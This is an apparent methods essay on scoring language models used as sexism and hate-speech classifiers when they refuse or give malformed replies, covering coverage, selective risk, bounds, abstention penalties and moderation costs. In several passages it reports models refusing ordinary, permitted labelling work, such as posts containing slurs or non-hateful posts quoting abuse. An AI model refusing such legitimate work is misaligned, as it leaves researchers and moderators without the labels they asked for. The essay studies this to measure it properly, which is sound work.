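Replies that are unreadable for other reasons need their own column. In the test of model judges by Bellibatlu and colleagues, the Claude Sonnet model that refused 24.7% of the relevance comparisons gave malformed output on another 22.4%. Gemma 4 31B, an open Google model, gave malformed output on 9.2% and never refused. A better script might recover Gemma's missing answers, but it could not recover answers that a model refused to give.

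### Accuracy together with coverage

For a shorter summary, the researcher can report accuracy on the answered posts next to coverage, which here means 88% accuracy at 86% coverage. This pair of numbers comes from selective classification, the study of classifiers that may decline to answer. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) defines such a system as two functions. The first gives every text a label, and the second decides whether to release that label or abstain. Selective risk is the error rate on the released labels alone:

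Selective risk = wrong labels / labels given = (34 + 69) / 860 = 0.120

*Calibrated Selective Classification* (2022) credits the practice of evaluating risk against coverage to a 2010 paper by El-Yaniv and Wiener.

A system that abstains more often can usually make fewer errors on the rest, and a risk-coverage curve shows how the two change together. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) explains how to draw it. The researcher sorts the texts from most to least confident, computes the error rate for the first text, the first two, and so on, and plots each rate against the share of texts included. If the invented model also reported its confidence, three points on its curve might be:

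| Posts included, most confident first | Coverage | Wrong labels | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 40% | 16 | 4.0% |
| 600 | 60% | 42 | 7.0% |
| 860 | 86% | 103 | 12.0% |

The curve stops at 86% because the model gave no labels to the posts it refused. The area under the curve, a common summary, equals the average selective risk across all levels of coverage. For a model that refuses, this average omits the right-hand end of the curve, where errors are usually most common, so comparing its area with that of a model that answers everything would favor the model that refuses.

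Single error rates can mislead in the same way. Suppose a second model, B, labels all 1,000 posts and gets 150 wrong, an error rate of 15% compared with the first model's 12%. If 60 of those errors are among the 140 posts B is least sure about, then leaving out those posts reduces its errors to 90 in 860, or 10.5%. B therefore has a lower error rate than the first model at the same 86% coverage.

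Researchers can also fix an acceptable error rate and see how much coverage each model achieves. *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (2024) gives a maximum risk of 5% as an example. It describes selective risk as the risk of a "silent" failure, meaning a wrong prediction that the system accepted. A moderator who acts on the model's labels needs to know this risk, but it doesn't cover the posts the model left unlabelled.

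In this theory, a classifier abstains when it is likely to be wrong, but safety training may make a language model refuse posts that are easy to classify. In the earlier test with explicit and subtle sexism, the model would have misclassified 11.5% of the 800 posts if it had answered them all. If it refused only the 40 explicit posts, coverage would fall to 95% and the error rate would rise to 11.8%. The formulas for risk and coverage still work for refusals, but a researcher can't assume that a model that refuses more is more reliable when it answers.

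### What the scores could have been

The refused posts might have received any labels, so the researcher can calculate the lowest and highest scores the model could have had. If it had labelled all 140 wrongly, it would have 757 correct labels, and if it had labelled them all correctly, it would have 897. The same two cases give the limits for the other measures:

| Measure | Lowest possible | Highest possible |
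|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.757 | 0.897 |
| Recall | 0.544 | 0.864 |
| Precision | 0.513 | 0.758 |
| F1 | 0.528 | 0.807 |

The refusal-as-error rule gives the lowest scores. The highest F1 is well above the best fixed rule's 0.726, because any rule that gives all refusals the same label mislabels some of them.

Economists call this approach partial identification. According to *AI-Generated Measurements for Identification and Inference with Missing Data* (2026), the gap between the bounds on an average equals the share of missing outcomes times the width of the scale. A yes-or-no outcome such as "correct" is scored 0 or 1, so the gap is simply the missing share, which is 0.14 for accuracy (140 of 1,000 posts) and 0.32 for recall (80 of the 250 sexist posts).

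These bounds leave out sampling error, so they are not confidence intervals. With 1,000 posts, sampling error adds another two or three percentage points of uncertainty at each end of the accuracy range. A larger test would reduce that error, but the bounds would stay as far apart if the model kept refusing 14% of posts.

The method also works when nobody has labelled the posts. If a researcher runs the model on a new collection and gets the same totals, 205 posts labelled "sexist" and 140 refused, the share the model would call sexist is between 20.5% and 34.5%. This range does not show whether the model's labels would be correct.

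Researchers can narrow a wide range by making assumptions. If the model would have classified at least half of the refused posts correctly, its accuracy is at least 0.827. If it would have done as well on the refused posts in each class as on the answered posts in that class, its accuracy is 0.875. The economist Charles Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, describes this as a trade-off between the strength of the assumptions and that of the findings. He uses the term "incredible certitude" for exact figures that rest on assumptions nobody has good reason to believe, and notes that many researchers still prefer them to bounds. I think a paper should give both the bounds and the exact figure, since a reader may find the assumption behind 0.875 reasonable for one model and not for another.

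### When can two models still be ranked?

If two models' accuracy ranges don't overlap, the one with the higher range is better, whatever labels the refused posts would have received. A model that labels every post with an accuracy of 0.92 is better than the invented model, whose accuracy can't exceed 0.897, and one with an accuracy of 0.74 is worse.

Model B's accuracy of 0.85 falls inside the range. To beat it, the first model would have had to correctly label more than 93 of the 140 refused posts, or about two thirds. Reporting this break-even number is more useful than saying only that the ranges overlap, because readers can judge how plausible it is.

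Bounds show how little the experiment by Muti and colleagues can settle about prompts. Their two sets of scores for Llama3-8B are the two ends of the range for each of the six English prompts. Of the 15 possible pairs of prompts, only three have ranges that don't overlap:

- The plain few-shot prompt (0.719 to 0.827) beats the plain zero-shot prompt (0.609).
- The plain few-shot prompt also beats the zero-shot Toulmin prompt (0.452 to 0.643).
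- The few-shot assumption prompt (0.616 to 0.914) beats the plain zero-shot prompt, though by so little at its lower end that chance could explain it.

The effect of asking for the implied assumption in a few-shot prompt, which reverses under the two fixed rules, remains undecided.

One model can be better than another even when their ranges overlap. Suppose two models refuse the same 100 of 1,000 posts. Of the remaining 900, the first labels 830 correctly and the second 760. Their accuracy ranges, 0.83 to 0.93 and 0.76 to 0.86, overlap. But for the second model to be more accurate overall, it would have to get over 70 more of the 100 refused posts right than the first. If the two would do about equally well on those posts, the first model is about seven points more accurate.

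*What Unlinked Aggregates Still Prove* (2026) takes a similar approach to comparing two systems that rank items for users. One of its baselines applies Manski's worst-case bound directly to the difference between the systems. The paper contrasts its bounds with methods that produce a single estimate. Those methods are right only if the researcher has correctly modelled either the missing outcomes or the reasons they are missing. Bounds need neither model, which is a considerable advantage with refusals because outsiders rarely know exactly what triggers them.

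### Should a score reward or punish abstaining?

The scoring rule determines whether a model does better by guessing or by abstaining. If an invalid reply counts as wrong, as in the main accuracy figure of *Beyond Binary Classification*, guessing can raise the score but never lower it. Selective risk, which is the error rate on only the posts a model labels, can reward abstaining instead. A model could label its ten easiest posts correctly, refuse the rest and get a perfect score.

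The choice changes which model scores higher in that study. The models first decided whether a video was sexist, then named the type of sexism. Gemini 2.0 Flash, given the transcript and images, named no type for about a third of the sexist YouTube videos because it had not labelled them sexist. Claude 3.7 Sonnet missed about a tenth. Gemini had the higher macro-F1 (79.3 to 76.3) when each model was scored only on the sexist videos it had classified, but Claude led 72.8 to 64.6 when the missed videos were included. These omissions were wrong answers rather than refusals, but a high refusal rate could produce the same reversal.

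A compromise is to give one point for a correct label, zero for abstaining, and minus *k* points for a wrong label. If the chance of being right is q, answering is worth q − k(1 − q) points on average. That is more than zero only when:

q > k / (1 + k)

With a penalty of 3, a model should answer only if it is more than 75% sure. With a penalty of 1, the threshold is 50%. On a yes-or-no test, the more likely label always has at least a 50% chance of being right, so abstaining can score better than choosing that label only if the penalty is greater than 1.

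The invented model has 757 correct and 103 wrong labels, and Model B has 850 and 150:

| Penalty for a wrong label | First model | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 757 | 850 |
| 1 | 654 | 700 |
| 3 | 448 | 400 |

The first model moves ahead when the penalty is about 2. The right penalty depends on what the labels are for, but the researcher should choose it before seeing the results and state it in the prompt, so that a model can take it into account.

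Even then, the formula applies only when a model abstains because it is unsure. A model that refuses every post containing a slur, even when it could label the post confidently, may not change its behaviour when the penalty changes. A benchmark that rewards abstention would still credit these refusals as caution. Penalising abstention instead gives companies a reason to reduce these refusals, but also to train models to guess.

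### Offering a "can't say" option

In *People Make Better Edits*, Sen, Assenmacher and colleagues (2023) let ChatGPT and Flan-T5, an open Google model, abstain in a sexism test. The prompt explained what makes a text sexist, gave examples, and asked for one of three answers: "sexist", "non-sexist" or "can't say". It told the models to use "can't say" as little as possible and to explain why in one sentence whenever they used it.

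Sen and colleagues counted every reply not explicitly marked "sexist" as "non-sexist". This included any refusals, as well as answers of "can't say", which the instructions allowed.

In their similar prompt for hate speech, they told the models to label a text hateful if unsure, but also offered "can't say" as an answer. The same doubt could therefore end up as "hateful" or "not hateful", depending on which instruction a model followed.

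Sen and colleagues reported how many replies failed to meet their requirements. For ChatGPT, the rate on the five sexism test sets ranged from 0.5% to 11.2%, and was 5.3% on EDOS. On two hate speech sets, it reached 34% and 52%. They found that removing the malformed replies did not significantly change the results.

That check is reassuring about the choice between two rules, but it doesn't show what labels the missing posts would have received. In the set with the 11.2% rate, about 730 of the 6,555 posts got malformed replies, which is more than the 699 posts that are sexist. The model's recall could be almost anything if most of those replies concerned sexist posts, but the bounds on it would be narrow if nearly all concerned harmless ones. A table with coverage for each class would have shown how wide the bounds are.

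Models may also fail to use the option when they should. *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) tested four models as judges of claims with evidence on both sides and allowed them to answer "Conflicting". The study also asked each judge separately whether the evidence contained both support and refutation. Two judges passed the study's checks on this question, but both sometimes quoted evidence on each side and still gave a one-sided verdict. A low rate of "can't say" in a sexism test is therefore weak evidence that the model found the posts clear, especially if the prompt discouraged that answer.

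It would help to compare "can't say" answers with the votes of individual annotators. If a model mostly abstains on posts the EDOS annotators disagreed on, it is probably responding to real ambiguity. If it abstains just as often on posts they all agreed on, its "can't say" answers may just be polite refusals.

### Asking again or passing the post on

Researchers who need a label for every post can try to get the missing ones, most easily by asking the same model again with a simpler prompt. Llama3-8B would have been a good candidate for this in the experiment by Muti and colleagues, because it gave no label for 44.3% of the English messages with the zero-shot assumption prompt but labelled all of them with the plain prompt.

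The new score would measure the two prompts combined. The assumption prompt produced correct labels for 44.8% of the messages. The plain prompt caught 60.9% of the whole set, and if it caught the same share of the refused messages, recall would rise to about 0.72. But the plain prompt would then have supplied over a third of the correct labels, so the score would no longer show whether spelling out the assumption helps.

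Another option is to send refused posts to a second model. Suppose it labels all 140 refused posts in the invented test, catching 60 of the 80 sexist ones and clearing 48 of the 60 others:

| Stage | Posts labelled | Correct labels | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 860 | 757 | 0.880 |
| Second model | 140 | 108 | 0.771 |
| Whole procedure | 1,000 | 865 | 0.865 |

The accuracy of 0.865 describes the whole procedure, so someone who used the first model alone would not get it. The first two rows don't show that the second model is worse, because it was given only the posts that the first had refused. If a person labelled those posts instead and made no mistakes, accuracy would be 0.897, the top of the range calculated earlier, and 14 percentage points of that would come from the person's labels.

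*When in Doubt, Consult* uses a system of this kind for sexism detection, but it forwards posts because of low confidence rather than refusal. A small Llama model, trained for the task, labels each post and gives a confidence score. If the score is below a threshold, a larger model plays six characters, including a linguist, a legal expert and a victim of sexism, who give their opinions, debate them and may revise them. Another step summarises the debate, and a judge model chooses the final label. This takes nine model calls for each forwarded post.

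On the yes-or-no EDOS task, the small model alone had a macro-F1 of 0.8986, and the full procedure reached 0.9214. The larger models that played the characters and the judge scored only 0.6421 and 0.6332 with a plain prompt and no training, so 0.9214 doesn't describe any of the three models on its own. The paper's introduction attributes a gain of 3.9 points to passing posts on to the larger models, but its results show a gain of 2.3 over the small model. The 3.9 points match the lead over the best earlier system, which also reflects better training of the small model.

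The second stage can also make classification worse. In the most detailed EDOS categories, the F1 for posts that support the mistreatment of individual women fell from 0.408 to 0.188 with the same panel, though the test set has only 21 of these posts. The paper suggests that the characters introduced viewpoints that didn't fit the annotators' conventions.

A researcher could adapt this system by passing refusals, as well as low-confidence labels, to a second model. The thresholds and the choice of second model should come from separate development data, since a researcher who keeps trying new prompts on the refused test posts will eventually find one that gives the result they want. The researcher should also save each first reply, because after enough attempts a model that refuses often could look identical to one that never refuses.

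### Doubt and policy need different codes

"I can't tell whether this is a quotation" and "I can't engage with hateful content" both leave a post without a label, but they call for different responses:

| Code | Invented example | What the researcher could try |
|---|---|---|
| Doubt | "I can't tell whether this is a quotation." | Add context or ask a person |
| Policy refusal | "I can't engage with hateful content." | Reword the request or use another model |
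| Unexplained refusal | "I'm sorry, I can't help with that." | Ask again and keep both replies |
| Filter block | An error code from the provider | Check the safety settings |
| Malformed reply | A reply that breaks off halfway | Fix the script or raise the token limit |

The reason given for a refusal also affects what we can infer about the post. Suppose that 50 of the 140 refusals in the invented test express doubt and the other 90 cite policy. If 20 of the posts in the first group and 60 in the second are sexist, the rate is 40% for doubt, 67% for policy and 57% overall. Recording all 140 as "sexist" would then be right for most of the policy refusals but wrong for most of the doubt refusals.

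A scale of how fully a model complied works for measuring how much help the model gives, but it could put a reply that expresses doubt and a policy refusal in the same category. *RefusalBench*, for example, used judges to sort replies into compliance, partial compliance, indirect refusal, direct refusal and no response, and resolved ties in favour of the more restrictive category.

#### Small choices in the coding

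The order of the checks can matter. *Three Invisible Failure Modes in Speech-Based Age Estimation for Child Safety* (2026) checks for an opening "yes" or "no" before it checks for refusal phrases, because models sometimes answer and then add wording that resembles a refusal. The order affected only 38 of its 23,544 yes-or-no replies, and recoding them changed five reported rates by at most 0.2 percentage points. In a sexism test, this order would correctly keep the label in "Yes, though I can't endorse this language", but it would also record "No, I can't help with that" as "not sexist". Asking for "sexist" or "not sexist" instead of "yes" or "no" would avoid this confusion.

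The position of a refusal phrase can also help show whether a reply is a refusal. In one of the datasets in *Refusal Is Not Scored*, a search for such phrases flagged 67 replies. Hand coding confirmed 63 of them as refusals, including all 54 in which the phrase came at the start. The other four were long, substantive answers with the phrase in the middle. Counting them as refusals raised the measured ratio between the two groups' refusal rates from 2.15 to 2.25.

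Researchers also have to decide what to divide by to get a refusal rate. Suppose 20 of 100 replies are refusals and another 10 are too ambiguous to classify. The refusal rate is 20% if the ambiguous replies stay in the total but don't count as refusals, 22% if they are dropped, and 30% if they count as refusals. The age study prints the number of valid replies behind every rate. Because it tested each child's voice several times, it also calculated its margins of error by resampling children, not replies. A sexism test that asks about each post several times should likewise resample posts.

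### What a paper should report

- The exact prompt, model version, test dates and safety settings, and how many times the researchers asked about each post.
- A table of labels, refusals and other invalid replies for each true class, with coverage for each class.
- Separate counts for doubt, policy refusals, unexplained refusals, filter blocks and malformed replies.
- How the researchers detected refusals, and how many flagged and unflagged replies a person checked.
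- Accuracy, precision and recall on the answered posts, always next to coverage.
- The lowest and highest possible value of each main score, and whether the ranking of models or prompts holds across that range.
- The rule behind any single headline score, chosen before the researchers saw the results.
- Scores before and after any second attempt, with the number of labels that each model or person supplied.
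- The original replies, where the licence and the privacy of the people who wrote the posts allow it.

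## Does the right rule depend on what the labels are for?

A research paper can report refusals in a separate column, but a moderator has to take down each refused post, publish it or pay someone to read it. The mathematics of this choice goes back to Chow's *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970), which describes the best rule for when a pattern recognition system should decline to answer.

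*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the rule for two classes. The penalty is 1 for a wrong label, 0 for a right label, and c for declining. The system should answer "sexist" if the probability that the post is sexist is above 1 − c, answer "not sexist" if it is below c, and decline in between. If c is 0.2, the cut-offs are 0.8 and 0.2.

Chow's rule needs a probability for each post, and a refusal doesn't provide one. But a researcher can hand-label a sample of the refused posts to estimate p, the share of refused posts that are sexist, and use p as the probability for each of them. The expected loss from labelling a refused post "sexist" is then (1 − p) times the loss from a false flag, and the expected loss from labelling it "not sexist" is p times the loss from a miss. The loss from human review is the same whatever p is.

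The invented model from earlier sections refused 140 of 1,000 posts in a collection where 25% were sexist, which made p 57%. In a collection of 10,000 posts where only 5% were sexist, it refused 920 and p was 17%. If both kinds of error cost 1 and a review costs 0.2, the average cost per refused post (with the total in brackets) is:

| Action | p = 57%, 140 refusals | p = 17%, 920 refusals |
|---|---|---|
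| Label all "sexist" | 0.43 (60) | 0.83 (760) |
| Label all "not sexist" | 0.57 (80) | 0.17 (160) |
| Send all to a person | 0.20 (28) | 0.20 (184) |

Review has the lowest penalty for the first collection, and "not sexist" has the lowest for the second. In the first, review remains the best choice until its penalty exceeds 0.43, after which "sexist" is better. In the second, review is best only if its penalty is below 0.17. Review is never the best choice when its penalty is more than half that of an error, because one of the two labels is always right for at least half of the posts.

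This assumes that reviewers make no mistakes. If they mislabel one post in ten, the real cost of a review rises from 0.2 to 0.3, though neither choice in the table changes.

The estimate of p can also be wrong. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the probabilities contain errors. A researcher who hand-labels 50 refused posts and gets 17% has a margin of error of about ten points either way, so the true share could easily be above the 20% cut-off. A wrong choice this close to the cut-off adds little loss, since reviewing all 920 posts gives a loss of 184 instead of 160. The loss is much larger if the researcher takes p from a test set full of sexism. Someone who assumed 57% and had no reviewers would label all 920 posts "sexist", for a loss of 760.

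### Misses and false flags rarely cost the same

Let M be the cost of a miss and F the cost of a false flag. Without human review, "sexist" is the cheaper label only if:

p > F / (F + M)

If a miss and a false flag are equally bad, the threshold is one half, the same as for accuracy. F1 has a lower threshold, so using it implicitly treats a miss as worse than a false flag, by a ratio that few researchers who report F1 have chosen. For the invented model, with an F1 of 0.598, counting refusals as "sexist" raises the score whenever p is above 0.30. That threshold is right only if a miss is about 2.3 times as bad as a false flag. For a model with an F1 of 0.40, a miss would have to be four times as bad.

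If a platform published every post the model refused to label, 80 sexist posts from the first collection would stay up, nearly a third of the sexist posts in it. These may also be the posts that moderators most want to catch, if slurs and threats are what make the model refuse.

#### Who gets flagged by mistake?

Texts wrongly flagged as sexist are often objections to sexism. Dutta and Banducci collected tweets from 2022 about female members of the UK Parliament, mostly around political controversies such as a newspaper story alleging that Angela Rayner had crossed and uncrossed her legs to distract Boris Johnson. Annotators classified 1,343 tweets as sexist, anti-sexist or neither, and five fairly small open models did the same.

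The models often mistook anti-sexist tweets for sexist ones, including one complaining that Conservatives had "resorted to misogynist slurs" because a politician frightened them. The models also labelled "But she is the right gender" as anti-sexist when the annotators considered it sexist. Mistral-7B did best overall, with accuracy as high as 84%, but its macro-F1 never rose above 54%, which suggests that it did well mainly on the neutral tweets.

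Three annotators labelled each of 510 tweets, and when they disagreed, the study took the least popular label as the correct answer, which is unusual. A tweet could therefore count as anti-sexist with only one vote. However, no tweet received both a "sexist" and an "anti-sexist" vote, so a model that called one of these anti-sexist tweets "sexist" contradicted all three annotators. The other 833 tweets had only one annotator each.

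The models' confidence would not have helped a moderator find these mistakes. One measure was perplexity, which is lower when a model assigns its output a higher probability. With one of the prompts, Mistral's perplexity averaged 1.25 on tweets the annotators disagreed about and 1.24 on tweets they agreed about. Dutta and Banducci recommend human review during heated political events instead of relying on the model's confidence.

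These are wrong labels, not refusals. We can't learn much about refusals from the study, because a second model matched free-text replies to the nearest label, and the researchers deleted stray words or recoded them as "neither". But in the hate speech test by Sun and colleagues, GPT-5 also often refused to label posts that use hateful material without being hateful. A platform that removes refused posts may therefore silence the same people through both the model's wrong labels and its refusals.

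Suppose a platform decides that removing an objection to sexism is twice as bad as missing a sexist post. The threshold rises to two thirds, so at a p of 57%, "not sexist" has the lower expected loss even though most of the refused posts are sexist. If the platform worries more about threats and counts a miss as five times as bad as a false flag, the threshold falls to one sixth. "Sexist" then has a slightly lower expected loss even at a p of 17% (0.83 compared with 0.87). In both cases, sending the post to review has a lower expected loss (0.2) than either label.

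Specific numbers for these costs are hard to justify. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) notes that they are usually unknown in practice, and limits how often the classifier may abstain instead of assigning a cost to each error. A moderation team may find a limit easier to set, because it knows roughly how many posts its staff can read in a day.

### Content moderation

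Moderation software does something with every post the model refuses to classify, even if nobody planned for it. If the software hides the post, the author is treated as if the post had been flagged, so counting refusals as "sexist" correctly describes the whole system. If it publishes the post, counting them as "not sexist" does.

The harm from a false flag also depends on whether the platform holds the post or deletes it. If a reviewer releases a harmless post after an hour, the harm is small, though an hour's delay may matter more during a fast-moving political argument.

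AI companies' documentation explains how to recognise a refusal but mostly lets the developer decide what happens to the post. OpenAI's *Structured Outputs*, a guide to making models reply in a fixed format, says that refusals appear in a separate field. The sample code prints the refusal, and a comment tells developers to handle the error case themselves.

Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* (November 2026 version) covers refusals by the safety classifiers that run alongside its Claude models. It tells developers to discard any partial output and explains how to resend the request to another model. A refusal can come with a category, such as "cyber" or "bio", and harmless work can trigger several of these categories, according to the guide. None of the named categories is hate speech, which would presumably come under "general_harms". That category also describes the request, so it doesn't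 show that the post was sexist.

One category of refusal is caused by the prompt rather than the post. Asking a model to write out its internal reasoning can trigger a refusal, and the guide lists a "reasoning" field in the requested output as a common cause. Many labelling prompts ask for a label and the reasoning behind it, so a platform that treats refusals as "sexist" could flag posts because of its own prompt. Anthropic suggests asking for a short explanation instead.

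Checking for the refusal code isn't enough either, because some refusals arrive as ordinary text. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals*, from September 2025, distinguishes these, which the model writes itself, from refusals by the safety classifiers. According to Google's *Process blocked responses*, filters may block either the request, before the model sees it, or the model's reply, and the developer can tell which from the returned fields. Google's *Gemini for filtering and moderation* tells developers not to use Gemini to detect images of child sexual abuse, because a separate filter will block those images, and directs developers to Google's child safety tools instead.

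Sample code can also contain a rule for refusals that nobody chose. In a September 2025 version of Anthropic's *Content moderation*, the basic example parses every reply as JSON, so a plain-English refusal would crash it. Whether the post then appears depends on the rest of the platform's software. Another example sends many posts at once and asks for a list of the ones that break the rules. If the model leaves out a post because it declines to classify it, the code treats that post as acceptable. This is in effect the refusal-as-not-sexist rule, and the output doesn't show that the model skipped anything.

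The same guide suggests asking for a risk level from 0 to 3, so that a platform can block the highest level automatically and send less certain cases to human reviewers. A platform could also send refusals to those reviewers without recording a risk level for them.

### Building a dataset

A wrong label in a training set can affect every post that the new classifier later labels, while the researcher pays to review each training post only once. Errors therefore matter more, relative to the cost of review, when the labels are used for training.

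Recording GPT-5's refusals as "hateful" would also mislabel two thirds of the posts that combine hateful-looking text and images but aren't hateful. A classifier trained on those labels could learn to treat quoting or joking about abuse as abuse. Random labelling mistakes would be less harmful because they wouldn't all push the classifier toward the same error.

Dropping the refused posts avoids false labels and loses little if there are plenty of other posts to use. But the new classifier is then trained on fewer difficult cases. Dutta and Banducci recommend adding more anti-sexist speech to training data, and dropping refusals could remove some that is already there. If the model refuses many anti-sexist posts, having people label the refused posts is the best use of a limited annotation budget. When there is no budget, the researcher can leave the label blank and mark the post as refused,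 so that later users don't mistake a guess for a judgement.

### Estimating how common sexism is

Some researchers only need to know how many posts are sexist, not which ones. In the collection of 10,000 posts where 5% are sexist, suppose the model again catches 80% of the sexist posts it answers and wrongly flags 10% of the others. It then labels 1,146 posts "sexist", or 11.5% of the collection, which is more than twice the true share. Counting the 920 refusals as "sexist" raises the estimate to 20.7%. Dropping them gives 12.6%.

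A researcher can avoid this choice by hand-labelling a random sample of the refused posts. If 17 of 100 are sexist, then about 156 of the 920 are. The margin of error is about 70 posts, or 0.7% of the whole collection. The other 820 refused posts don't need labels. The model's ordinary mistakes need a similar correction, and in this example they matter more than the refusals.

They matter more in a real study too. *Two Centuries of Sexism in British Parliament* (Khursheed, Sawkar and KhudaBukhsh, 2026) used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to classify 6,531 speeches from the House of Commons. The model first labelled whether each speech was about women's political rights and which side it took. It then labelled 886 of the 2,942 relevant speeches, or 30%, as containing sexism. The share was 54% among speeches against women's representation and 21% among speeches in favour.

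The study reports no refusals or invalid answers. The published counts by period add up to all 6,531 speeches, so every speech seems to have received a stance label. The format may be one reason. Khursheed and colleagues forced each reply into fixed fields, including true-or-false answers for hostile sexism and benevolent sexism (praise that confines women to certain roles), with no field for declining. OpenAI warns that its own version of this feature can lead a model to make up values when the input doesn't suit the format. Similarly, a model that would otherwise decline could answer "false" twice, and the speech would count as not sexist.

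We can't tell from the results whether that ever happened. But debates about votes for women are unlikely to trigger many refusals, and even a hidden refusal rate of 2% could change the 30% figure by at most two percentage points.

Missed sexism had a much larger effect. Two researchers labelled a random sample of 300 speeches, and the model caught fewer than half of those they considered sexist. The researchers labelled 77% of the opposing speeches and 38% of the supporting ones as sexist, compared with the model's 54% and 21%. The ratio between the two sides differed less than the percentages did. Opposing speeches were about twice as likely as supporting ones to be labelled sexist by the researchers, and 2.6 times as likely by the model.

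Refusals could be a bigger problem for studies of trends on social media. *Measuring Sexism in US Elections* (2025) used GPT-4 to sort tweets into categories of sexism and found an increase between the 2020 and 2024 elections, though the model's accuracy against human labels was only about 51%. In a study like this, more swearing in one year could cause more refusals, and counting them as "sexist" would exaggerate the increase. If the provider changed the model's safety training between two rounds of labelling, the refusals alone could produce a trend.

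### Comparing models

On a test with mostly sexist posts, the refusal-as-sexist rule can reward a model for answering less. Suppose three models are equally good at the posts they answer, catching 80% of the sexist ones and wrongly flagging 10% of the others. They differ only in how many posts they refuse, which they do at random. With refusals counted as "sexist", their F1 scores are:

| Posts refused | F1, 80% of posts sexist | F1, 25% of posts sexist |
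|---|---|---|
| None | 0.877 | 0.762 |
| Half | 0.883 | 0.507 |
| All | 0.889 | 0.400 |

The model that refuses everything ranks highest on the first test and lowest on the second. Reporting coverage and the range of possible scores is safer for a general comparison. Researchers also need to check which model supplied each label. If they switch on Anthropic's automatic retry, another Claude model may label the posts that the first one refused, and those labels will count towards the first model's score unless the script checks the model name in each reply.

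A platform choosing a model for its own use can compare total costs instead. In the invented test of 1,000 posts, the first model made 103 errors and refused 140 posts, while Model B answered everything and made 150 errors. If each error costs 1 and reviewing each refused post costs 0.2, the first model costs 131 (103 + 140 × 0.2) and Model B costs 150. The first model is cheaper as long as a review costs less than about 0.34.

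But the platform could also send Model B's 140 least certain posts to reviewers. Those posts contain 60 of its errors, so 90 would remain and the total cost would be 118. Model B then beats the first model with the same number of reviews, because its least certain posts contain more of its mistakes than the posts the first model refused to label do.
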